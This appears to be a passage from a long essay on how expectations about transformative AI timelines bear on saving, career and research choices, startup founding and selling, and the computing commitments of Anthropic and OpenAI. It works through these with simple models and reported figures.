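If AI takes over the work, the wages for it go to whoever owns the AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. Households therefore save not only for the ordinary return but also to be richer than other households on that day. With shares proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates in the model rise to 10–16%, from about 3% without this competition. No household gets ahead, because they all save more. Higher rates would also narrow the gap in the table. At r = 10%, the income that ends at automation is worth 3c with the three-year median and 6.7c with the longer one.

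Shares in AI companies may also gain value because they pay off in the same futures in which investors lose their wages, which makes them a form of insurance. The insurance is only partial because founders and early investors hold much of the relevant equity privately. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which a 1% yearly chance of a sudden leap in AI that displaces the typical investor roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen notes that one proposition (not the one about prices) is wrong as stated.

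Forethought, a research organization, argues in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that investments in today's leading AI companies are most valuable under short timelines. If AI takes longer, a slump is more likely to cut valuations, and other companies have more time to overtake the leaders.

Economists are less sure that capital in general will gain at labour's expense. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, observes that hammers have historically lost value when there weren't enough hands to use them. Machines that need no hands would remove this limit. But Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which people could live well without any human labour and yet labour stays valuable. Suppose their satisfaction from K units of machine output and L units of human labour is

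10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

With one unit each of labour and machine output, and prices equal to what one more unit adds, labour earns 9% of all income. With ten units of machine output, labour earns 99%, because people have almost everything that machines can give them. The essay presents this as a possibility, but still predicts that typical wages will probably shrink to a small fraction of their present share of the economy.

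The labour that stays scarce might be quite unlike today's engineering. One candidate, raised in Patel's June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, is services in which customers pay partly for a human's involvement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points to work with vague goals and results that take years to appear, because wages fall towards the cost of computing wherever a machine's output is cheap to measure and check. Even in such work, experts who check the AI's output produce data that trains it to replace them.

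### Waiting for better tools

Fast progress can also be a reason to delay work. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer if the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, following Moore's law.

Take a project that would last L years at today's speed. The available speed grows at a continuous rate g, and the project runs throughout at whatever speed was available when it began. If it begins after a delay of t years, it finishes at

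finish = t + L × e^(−gt)

A longer delay costs time before the start and saves time after it. The two balance when gL × e^(−gt) = 1, so

best delay = ln(gL) / g, if gL is greater than 1

Starting at once is best if gL is 1 or less, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of working speed and L is the project's length in years at today's speed. If speed doubles every year, g is 0.69, and the best delay for a three-year project is 1.06 years. The work then takes 1.44 years, so the project finishes after 2.5 years instead of three.

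After the best delay, the work always takes 1/g years, however long it would have taken without waiting. Under Moore's law that is 26 months, so Gottbrath and colleagues concluded that nobody should start a calculation that would take longer than that on existing computers. For a job of 41.2 months, an astronomer could take a year off, buy a new computer and finish 3.25 months sooner than by starting immediately. According to a footnote, the paper took two days to write, but other scientists used the result. *Computational Asteroseismology* cited it in 2001, after processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since its author's team finished building a specialized parallel computer.

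The rule depends on the improvement arriving. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same rule, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If speed never improves, the three-year project finishes after 4.06 years, so the person has risked a year to gain six months. Someone who is only 80% sure of the yearly doubling, and expects no improvement otherwise, should wait about nine months and will save less than three on average. Below 48% there is no reason to wait at all. (These figures assume a delay fixed in advance. A person who watches progress can start as soon as it stalls, although a stall is hard to tell from a few slow months.)

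The growth rate g must also describe the speed of the whole project. METR's time horizon can double every four months without a team becoming twice as fast. The engineer described earlier spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week typing code. If AI speeds up only that part, 0.9 years of a three-year project would benefit. If the speed of that part doubles every year, its gL is 0.62, so the engineer should start now.

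The larger difficulty for anyone applying the rule to AI is that most projects can switch tools halfway. If the three-year project starts today and always uses the latest speed, it finishes at

ln(1 + gL) / g

which is 1.62 years. If it starts after 1.06 years and then does the same, it finishes at 2.06. Any delay makes the finish later, so the gain from waiting has disappeared. What a delay still saves is labour, here one year of work instead of 1.62, and that is worth having if there is something better to do in the meantime.

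Ethan Mollick, who builds teaching games at Wharton, applied the rule to AI projects in 2024 in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. His main example was a voyage to Barnard's Star, which would take 12,000 years with present rockets and under fifty with a fusion drive that may be invented later. A reader replied that travellers who have left cannot install the new engine, but a company can adopt a new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. Mollick had spent years on games that GPT-4 partly replaced, and thought he could have waited. But he had reservations about the rule, because without those years he would not have known how to get an AI to build a game.

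Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the rule to developers who must finish training a model by a deadline. The best length for the run is again 1/g, which is about three and a half years if only chips improve, and six and a half months if algorithms also improve and budgets grow. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* then examined 95 actual runs. The longest lasted six months, which fits most of the limits in the original analysis, but developers didn't seem to be timing their runs this way. Their chips were on average two and a half years out of date. New chips come out only every year or two, so a short delay often brings nothing better, and developers lose attention and customers when they release late. Epoch AI, which published the original analysis, has since added that developers can, with some engineering effort, bring new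 chips into a run already under way.

### Unequal errors and steps that can be undone

So far the arithmetic has averaged over early and late dates, but the two ways of being wrong seldom cost the same. Let C be the cost of preparing for early automation that doesn't come, and D the cost of being unprepared when it does. If preparation works, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of early automation is above

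C / (C + D)

A founder who would lose one month's profit by preparing needlessly, and nine months' by failing to prepare when it was needed, should prepare if the chance of needing it is above 10%. The calculation doesn't use the median date. Greenblatt's estimate of a 30% chance of AI R&D parity by the end of 2028 would easily justify this founder's preparations. Ord compares people who ignore such a probability to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find it credible that it won't.

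By the same formula, acting as if automation will be late can be the better choice. A person who spends their savings because they expect AI to change everything in 2027 may be poor in 2035. Amodei faces a similar problem when Anthropic commits to paying for computing power before it knows how much demand there will be.

When being wrong in either direction is expensive, it helps to choose steps that can be undone. Suppose a product costs 10 to build and has a 50% chance of earning 16, which happens if automation doesn't arrive within five years. Otherwise it earns nothing. Committing the whole 10 at the start loses 2 on average. Now suppose the founder can spend 3 in the first year and then spend the other 7 only if the prospects look good. If the first year always shows correctly whether the product will succeed, this plan gains 1.5 on average. If the first year gives the right answer only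 80% of the time, the plan loses 0.1 on average, which is still better than committing everything at the start but not enough to make the product worthwhile.

That last case is probably nearer to the truth. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be left. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept his median of 2038 but could not rule out a wait of only nine months. So someone who plans to stay flexible until the date is clear may never decide. Uncertainty is still a reason not to tie up money for long periods, as Sevilla and colleagues point out for training runs. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uncertainty can lower total investment in AI.

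Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that someone who prepares for an early date has time to make a new plan if AI turns out to be slower, while someone who prepares for a late date may not have time if it comes sooner. He suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived, though he calls this very simplistic. He makes an exception for work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a community, because nobody can rush it at the end.

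Some choices are reasonable whatever the date. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), favoured building general resources early, such as money, influence and skills, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. Specific research done decades ahead might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, since it could address the wrong problem or take far more effort without later tools. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even an unfinished research programme keeps some value if a later AI can continue it, which may soften Ord's conclusion.

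A choice that works reasonably well whether automation comes early or late usually has a lower best-case payoff. Suppose a five-year product would be worth 10 if automation is late and nothing if it is early, while a good relationship with customers would be worth 8 if it is late and 4 if it is early. The product is worth more on average only if the chance of early automation is below one in three. Someone whose estimate moves between 20% and 50% from month to month has a good reason to choose the relationship, since it is worth only slightly less on average even if the lower figure is right.

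### Acting where the work matters most

People who want to influence how AI turns out often give extra weight to early dates. They argue that each scenario should be weighted by its probability multiplied by how much their work would achieve in it. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its dangers, so each person's work matters more. They can also choose their work better, because they probably know which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved.

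A post in the newsletter Multiplier shows how much this weighting can change a decision. Someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that would make them 40% more effective in each year up to 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options tie, because five years at 1.4 times the usual rate equal seven years of ordinary work. With a probability distribution over arrival dates instead of a single date, the degree comes out slightly ahead. Its lead grows when the post weights the years by the share of important decisions about AI expected to fall in them, with 15% before 2029 and 45% from 2029 to 2036. Finally, the post assumes that work does three times as much good in worlds where those decisions come before 2029, which raises the weight of the years before 2029 to 44% of the total and makes the degree the worse choice.

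The factor of three is a guess, which the post adapted from an internal survey on a slightly different question, but the post's conclusion would hold with a smaller factor. The degree adds 40% to the later years, which have a weight of 45, for a gain of 18, and gives up the years before 2029, which have a weight of 15. The degree is therefore the worse choice if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as later work. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt that early work has much of an advantage, or dispute the 15% and 45%.

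Forethought doubts that every kind of work should concentrate on early dates. It estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if full automation of AI R&D came by 2035 instead of 2027, because people would have more time to build up money and knowledge. If both dates were equally likely, someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 30–50% more in that case. Forethought judged that experienced researchers probably could and that funders probably couldn't. It also acknowledged that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed the ranking of the dates.

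A common objection is that this reasoning gives people an excuse to ignore what will probably happen. If early automation has a 10% chance, work must be more than nine times as valuable in that case as in the other 90% to justify giving early automation most of the weight, and people can easily choose such a number to support a conclusion they already like. The argument also applies poorly to private decisions. A reader of *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argued that saving money to spend after AGI is a bad strategy, and another replied that people should prepare for the futures that might last a long time and that they can affect. That is sensible advice about where effort does the most good, but people still have to pay rent in the futures they decided not to prepare for.

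Ord accepts that early dates should get somewhat more weight than their probability, and wants governments and universities to do more of this. He worries that people already working on AI safety are betting on an early date rather than hedging against one, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone in the field is doing. The Multiplier post, using its own weights, concludes that the field's current balance may be about right.

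## What founders build, and whether they start at all

Founders who expect AI to do most engineering work within a few years have to ask whether a company started now will have time to earn anything. Jordan Fisher raised this question in June 2025 at the AI Startup School of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches new companies. He had gone through Y Combinator as a founder and was running an alignment research team, which works on making AI do what people intend. According to Summify's *Ask These Questions Before Starting An AI Startup*, he thought AGI was extremely likely within a few years and told founders to plan for it in two to three years.

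Founders more often hear that they should build for the next model, designing a product around what AI will probably be able to do in six months. Fisher thought this was too short a view because AGI would also change whom a company hires, how it sells and what its customers need. Yet according to *Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions* (2025), an automated summary of the talk, he had spent his career predicting technology trends and could now see only about three weeks ahead. He didn't tell founders not to start a company, but he wanted them to choose it knowing that "this might be the last company you build."

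At the 2026 event, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Garry Tan of Y Combinator all said that there had never been a better time to start a company. An attendee from the law firm Fredrikson (2026) recorded two reasons, that AI weakens the advantage of established companies and that a single founder with AI agents can do more than ever. The attendee found this persuasive but warned of survivor bias, since the audience heard only from people who had succeeded. The speakers also benefit when more people start companies, because Nvidia sells chips, OpenAI sells models and Y Combinator owns shares in startups.

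The point about small teams is the stronger of the two. Fisher had already questioned the other, because established companies get the same agents and already have customers. Cheap tools also help every rival founder. About a quarter of the people Fredrikson's attendee met were working on some version of a secure sandbox, a sealed-off place for AI to run.

Fisher's dates are compatible with the 2026 speakers' advice. If only two or three years remain, starting now is better than starting next year, provided the product can pay for itself quickly.

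The decision is harder for a student who would have to give up a degree. Suppose the student has one year left and the company would be worthless once automation arrives. With a three-year median, there is a 21% chance of automation during that year, so finishing the degree lowers the company's expected value by about a fifth. With a fourteen-year median, it lowers it by about 5%. If the company's expected value is $300,000, leaving early gains $63,000 in the first case and $15,000 in the second. The student has to weigh this gain against what the degree would add to later earnings, which is also smaller if timelines are short, because fewer years of wages remain. But most startups fail, and the degree is most useful to people whose companies fail. Better tools would also make the company cheaper to build a year later. A student whose university allows a leave of absence can try the company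 without giving up the degree.

### More graduates call themselves founders

SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm with data on more than 650 million people's careers, found that 2025 graduates of the top 20 American computer science programmes were twice as likely to call themselves founders as 2022 graduates. SignalFire attributes the rise to a poor job market and better tools, although short timelines could also produce one. The 2025 graduates were 45% less likely to get a job at one of 12 large technology companies, which had sharply cut their junior hiring. They could also use AI to build a working prototype and find users without first spending years at a big company.

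Asher Bantock, SignalFire's head of research, told IT Brew in *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* that new graduates have to gain experience outside the usual internships and entry-level jobs. Someone who starts a company to get that experience presumably expects to use it later, so they probably don't believe that engineering careers are about to end.

Comparing with 2022 probably makes the rise look larger, because that was the peak of the hiring boom, when starting a company meant turning down unusually good offers. People can also call themselves founders while they look for work. Experienced engineers seem to be staying in their jobs. Their attrition rate at the large companies was about 9%, compared with 13% in sales and design. A rush to start companies before it was too late should have raised that rate, although a weak job market would hold it down. SignalFire's data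 come from career records, which don't show what anyone expected of AI, and a count of graduates misses students who left without a degree.

### What customers will still buy

Much of Fisher's talk was about customers. Startups have long relied on big companies being slow to adopt new technology, which gives a young firm time to establish itself. Big companies with strong AI agents will choose products faster, and they may have the agents write software instead of buying it. Fisher also said it was possible that making software easier to write would raise customers' standards and so leave room for excellent products.

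AI makes code cheaper for software sellers as well as their customers, so cheaper code alone doesn't determine whether customers will write their own software. If a company could write a program for $1 million, or license one for $20,000 and spend another $30,000 fitting it to its own systems, it would buy the licence. If AI then made code 40 times cheaper for everyone, writing the program would cost $25,000. Even if the licence fell to $500, fitting it would still cost $30,000, so the company would write its own. But if AI also halved the cost of fitting, licensing would cost $15,500 and the company would license again. (The example leaves out maintenance, which a seller can spread over many customers.) A founder who worries that customers will build their own software should therefore put a lot of effort into making the product easy to fit to customers' systems.

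Fisher expected a startup to gain only a year or two of advantage from clever engineering, such as sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. He thought custom data had lost much of its value too, because general models now do well without it. He made an exception for knowledge that isn't on the internet, such as what TSMC and ASML staff know about making advanced chips and the machines that produce them. He also recommended working on hard physical problems in energy, infrastructure, manufacturing and robotics.

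This advice is hard to reconcile with his timeline. Building a factory or developing a new kind of robot can easily take five years, so a company that does either makes sense mainly if its income continues after AGI. Fisher was betting that it would, because these problems might stay hard even for very capable AI.

Trust was another possible advantage. Fisher noted that a person had to check an AI model's work after about five minutes, whereas future agents might run for days and change a customer's databases. Customers would then have to trust the company behind the agent, and a small automated company has few employees who might object to wrongdoing or report it. He suggested that companies commit to permanent audits by neutral AI systems, though customers would then have to trust the auditor. These systems would delete what they had seen once the company passed.

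Some of the same conclusions follow from tools that already exist. Steve Blank's *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival*, published in March 2026, argues that most startups more than two years old have an obsolete business plan, and it doesn't assume any date for AGI. Blank, who invests in startups, had just met a founder he backed six years earlier. The founder had spent five years on software for autonomous vehicles, and dozens of better-funded teams were now working on the same problem. The company's work fitting the software to an existing aircraft still set it apart. Blank also considers customer relationships, private data, regulatory approvals and deep knowledge of an industry worth keeping. He counts a large engineering team as a liability if the founder hired it to suit a slower pace of software development.

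Blank expects companies to charge for results, such as each support request an agent resolves, instead of for each employee who uses the software. *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, by the AI investor Elad Gil, describes the same change in customer support, where Zendesk sold software for support teams and Decagon and Sierra sell the support work itself. Gil thinks this greatly enlarges the market, because a startup can compete for money that companies now spend on labour.

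One reader replied to Blank that AI's demand for memory chips would cause a huge number of hardware startups to fail this year and in the years after. Gil also expects memory to be scarce for at least two years.

### Mechanize, a company with a distant date

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched Mechanize in April 2025 to automate software engineering, though they did not expect this to happen soon. All three came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Barnett thought AI that could do any computer-based job might be 10 to 20 years away, and the other two thought 20 to 30. Patel's interview with Besiroglu and Erdil, also published that April, opened with a segment called "AGI will take another 3 decades".

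The size of the market was one reason to start anyway. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) pointed out in *Mechanize, Inc* that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. A company can do well long before automation is complete, since 1% of American pay is $180 billion a year. They expected most of the money in AI to come from ordinary work, and much less from scientific genius.

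Erdil and colleagues based their product on their explanation for slow progress, which they blamed on a shortage of suitable training data. They argued that all the text available in 1980 would have been far too little to train GPT-4, even with enough computing power, and that AI agents were in a similar position in 2025. They proposed training a model first on data from professionals doing the job, so that it would succeed often enough to improve through reinforcement learning in a simulated workplace that grades its attempts. The simulations of the time were crude. For example, a connection to the office messaging program Slack had no search or notifications.

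Mechanize builds more realistic ones for AI developers. Agents add features, deploy applications and debug unfamiliar code, and the system grades the results, according to *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In May 2026 the company also released GBA Eval, a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that runs the console's software on another machine, from scratch. A full day was a reasonable length for a test less than a year after Fisher described models that needed checking every five minutes.

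Mechanize earns money while AI developers are still trying to automate work and might earn little once they succeed, so the company is worth more if that happens later. If c is its yearly income and the discount rate is 5%, the formula from the previous section gives a value of about 13c with a 25-year median and only 3.6c with a three-year median. The founders' long timelines therefore gave them more reason to start this particular company.

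Its income could still end much sooner. The large AI developers also build their own training environments. Erdil and colleagues hope that models will eventually become good enough to learn directly from real work, and developers would then need simulations less.

Despite their long timeline, the founders promised in their launch announcement to bring about full automation as soon as possible, and Barnett argued that the extra wealth would outweigh the lost jobs. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor for leaving a group that examined AI's effects to pursue this goal. Elmore objected to speeding AI up at all, so her objection would apply whichever timeline was right.

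Erdil has since shortened his timeline. His 2025 estimate of twenty to thirty years meant 2045 to 2055, but by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. The two estimates may not refer to exactly the same milestone, but the change is large for a year and a half. Even 2040 is too distant to make him an example of someone who builds because they think time is short.

### How many people to hire

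Mechanize had about 35 people in August 2026, when Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. A founder might keep a company small because they expect AI to do the work soon, or because AI already does some of it.

Blank attributes this to the tools. A first version of a product used to take months and now takes days or sometimes hours, and one person can occasionally do what once needed a team of developers. As a result, he says, investors can no longer take a working prototype as proof of a capable team. A hardware founder replied that his company could now do in five months what had taken two years. In an audience survey at the 2026 Startup School, more than half of the programmers who responded said they wrote code almost entirely through agents.

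SignalFire found that hiring at early-stage startups was only 4% below its 2019 level, even though individual teams were getting smaller. Its evidence for the smaller teams comes from Carta, which manages share ownership for startups. The mix of jobs has changed more than the total. These startups hired 7% more engineers than in 2019, but 22% fewer designers and 18% fewer marketing staff. Each engineering manager now has about 15 engineers, roughly a third more than before.

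Founders who expected AI to replace engineers within two years would probably not choose engineering as the job to expand. The increase fits better with cheaper tools, which make each engineer more productive and so more worth hiring. This is weak evidence about what founders believe, though, because a startup can lay off engineers if AI overtakes them. The figures also cover only young companies funded by the top 100 venture capital firms, so they leave out founders working alone on savings, who may be the clearest example of what the tools allow.

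Gil advises small startups not to take the idea of the tiny company too far. He thinks a team of five should keep adding people much as startups always have once customers clearly want its product. He expects older and larger companies, rather than startups, to hold their headcount steady as they grow over the next two to four years.

A founder also has to consider when recruits expect automation to arrive. Startups usually pay partly in shares that employees earn over four years. A recruit whose median forecast is three years would see about a 40% chance of earning all the shares before automation arrives, compared with 82% for a recruit whose median is fourteen years. If the company wouldn't survive automation, a recruit with short timelines should ask for more of the pay in cash.

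### When to sell

Gil said on a podcast that most companies are at their most valuable for only about 12 months, "and then it crashes out" (TechCrunch, *The 12-month window*). He admires the owners of Lotus, AOL and Broadcast.com for selling near the top. In April 2026 he wrote that, except for a handful of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that should not sell, founders of successful AI companies should seriously consider selling within the next 12 to 18 months.

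Gil's evidence is the internet boom. About 2,000 companies went public between 1995 and 2001, and only a dozen or two (about 1%) survived. He expects competition and changing demand to cause most AI companies to fail too, including many whose revenue is now rising fast. His argument doesn't depend on AGI, and he even thinks that a shortage of computing power may prevent any one laboratory from getting far ahead before 2028. Someone with Erdil's median of 2040 could follow the same advice, so an early sale is weak evidence of the seller's timelines.

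The decision depends on how fast the company is growing as well as on how soon the window might close. Let p be the chance that the company becomes worthless within a year, and g the growth in its value over that year if it doesn't. Waiting a year is better on average when

g > p / (1 − p)

If p is 50%, the company has to double in value to justify the wait. If automation is the only danger and its median arrival is three years away, p is 21% and the company has to grow by about 26%. If the median is fourteen years away, growth of 5% is enough. So for a founder who accepts anything like Gil's window, competition is a much more pressing reason to sell than AGI.

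Averages are a poor guide for a founder whose wealth is all in one company. A 50% chance of $25 million is worth more on average than a guaranteed $10 million, but many people would sensibly take the $10 million.

Mechanize would probably have received far less if it had sold in the spring. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so the new investors got only about 2% of the company. By August it was discussing a deal with Google at three times that valuation. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) reported that Google wanted to hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively. Under the proposed terms, Mechanize would stay in business and keep its technology. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to the Chinese portal 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu's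 LinkedIn profile listed August as his start date at Google DeepMind. But the case made the news because of the price, and companies that lost value while waiting get much less attention.

A founder who wants to sell because time is short needs a buyer who still expects to get the money back. A buyer with equally short timelines would pay little for a product that takes five years to develop, but might pay a lot for people who can improve its models within months. Google's deal fits that pattern, though Infobae reports that companies also choose such arrangements to avoid the antitrust scrutiny that a full takeover attracts. Google had already done similar deals with Character.AI in 2024 and the coding startup Windsurf in 2025. The Character.AI deal brought co-founder Noam Shazeer back to Google, which he has since left for OpenAI.

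## Investment in computing power and in young companies

The companies that build the largest AI models must order data centres a year or two before they can use them. In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't ordering far more computing power if he expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. His answer is the clearest public account of how a company uses its AI timeline to decide how much computing power to buy.

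### An order that could bankrupt the buyer

Amodei started from Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year since 2023 and was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. To match that revenue, Anthropic would have had to order $1 trillion of computing a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. He said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

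| Growth from $10 billion | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Yearly shortfall on a $1 trillion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| Ninefold a year (roughly) | $89 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

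Fivefold yearly growth gives a quarter of the revenue that tenfold growth would after two years, because the difference compounds. Even ninefold growth would have been ruinous. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. That would cover a $200 billion yearly shortfall for about nine months, or a $900 billion one for about two months.

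Amodei was fairly sure about the technology and much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the "country of geniuses" within one or two years, or five at the very most. AI might invent a cure quickly, for example, but people would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. The amount of computing power that was safe to order therefore depended on when the revenue would arrive.

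Patel objected that if other companies were slow to use the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei replied that extra computing brings diminishing returns in research. He said that raising research's share of a company's computing from 50% to 70% would allow a model only 1.4 times as large. He conceded that a rival spending $1 trillion a year would have some advantage over one spending $300 billion, but thought the rival might go bankrupt first. Patel found Amodei's caution sensible but thought it suited someone who expected to wait ten years. Amodei rejected that reading and predicted trillions of dollars in AI revenue before 2030.

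The bankruptcy argument assumes that the order uses up all the expected revenue. A company can survive a bad forecast if it orders less. Suppose it needs k dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing in order to break even. The largest order it can safely place is then

order = revenue in the bad case / k

The brokerage Ashika puts k for Anthropic at about 1.20 to 1.25, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question*. If the bad case is fivefold growth, the safe order for computing power in late 2027 is $200 billion to $208 billion a year, a fifth of what the trend would justify. Amodei concluded that Anthropic could support "hundreds of billions, not trillions". He had said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute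 Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

### How the forecast turned out

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Two more months at that pace would take it to about $100 billion, completing the tenfold growth that Amodei had not dared to rely on.

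The company's accounts show lower figures than his, apparently because he quotes annualized revenue at the end of each year. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, so growth was still close to tenfold in both 2024 and 2025. Another tenfold increase would require $45.9 billion in 2026. Anthropic had earned $33.2 billion by September, so it needed $12.7 billion in the last quarter, less than the $17.0 billion it earned in the quarter before.

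But growth within the year was uneven. Nolan reports that revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The third-quarter rate and October's rise each work out to a little under fivefold a year. If growth continues at that rate from $100 billion, revenue will be about $500 billion a year at the end of 2027. In that case, an order for $1 trillion would still have ruined the company, even after a year in which the tenfold trend held.

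Ordering too little computing power also had a cost. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and in the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, which cites both the short-term computing and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Anthropic did not publish the premium it paid. If the price was 50% above the long-term one, the premium was about $1.7 billion, or a tenth of the quarter's revenue. That is a large sum, but a company can survive it, so ordering too little can be a much less expensive error than ordering too much.

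An AI company's profits depend partly on errors in its forecast of demand, as Amodei explained to Patel with round numbers. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for serving customers and half for research. If it earns $150 billion from customers, it makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only $90 billion worth, serving them takes $30 billion of the computing. The company then loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of computing for research.

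Anthropic's actual split leans further towards research. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% of that went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue on average, and customers wanted more, so Anthropic gave up substantial income to build its next models. That choice is better evidence of short timelines than the size of its orders. In its prospectus, the company wrote that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. But a company afraid of losing customers to a better model would have reason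 to favour research even if AGI were decades away.

### What Anthropic has now promised to pay

By November, Anthropic had signed about $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds another $150–175 billion in arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. (Earlier reports gave totals of $518 billion and $807 billion because they counted different things, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains.)

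Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. This schedule matters more than the total, which looks reckless beside $33 billion of revenue. At Ashika's break-even ratio, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $141–147 billion to cover the commitments, less than double its October rate. It will surely order more, and the payments may rise towards 2030, so the true requirement is higher. The commitments fit a wide range of timelines between two extremes. Someone who expected trillions in revenue before 2030 and had no fear of being wrong would have signed for much more, while someone who expected ordinary software growth might have signed for less.

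Anthropic is at risk because it has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to pay it. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that about 70% of the $630 billion in the company's seven largest infrastructure contracts cannot be cancelled. Most customers pay by use and can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that as of June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and that it was offering discounts to customers who would sign for several years. Price competition has already begun, and lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

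Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72 over the same period, and Ashika expects it to fall further in early 2027 as new capacity arrives ahead of demand. If computing costs stayed the same, revenue could drop by about 30% from the $1.72 level before Anthropic reached Ashika's break-even point.

### OpenAI's larger bet

Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some other companies had not "written down the spreadsheet". He named no company, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* said he probably meant OpenAI, and Amodei stood to benefit from making a rival look careless. In 2025 OpenAI announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by electricity use, while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10.

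Amodei estimated that a gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI's plans would cost $300–450 billion a year once all the capacity was running, and Anthropic's $100–150 billion. OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualized revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. If OpenAI needs the same break-even ratio as Anthropic, its revenue would have to grow five- to eightfold from the $70 billion forecast, which would take until 2029 if it doubled every year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 1.2- to 1.9-fold from $100 billion.

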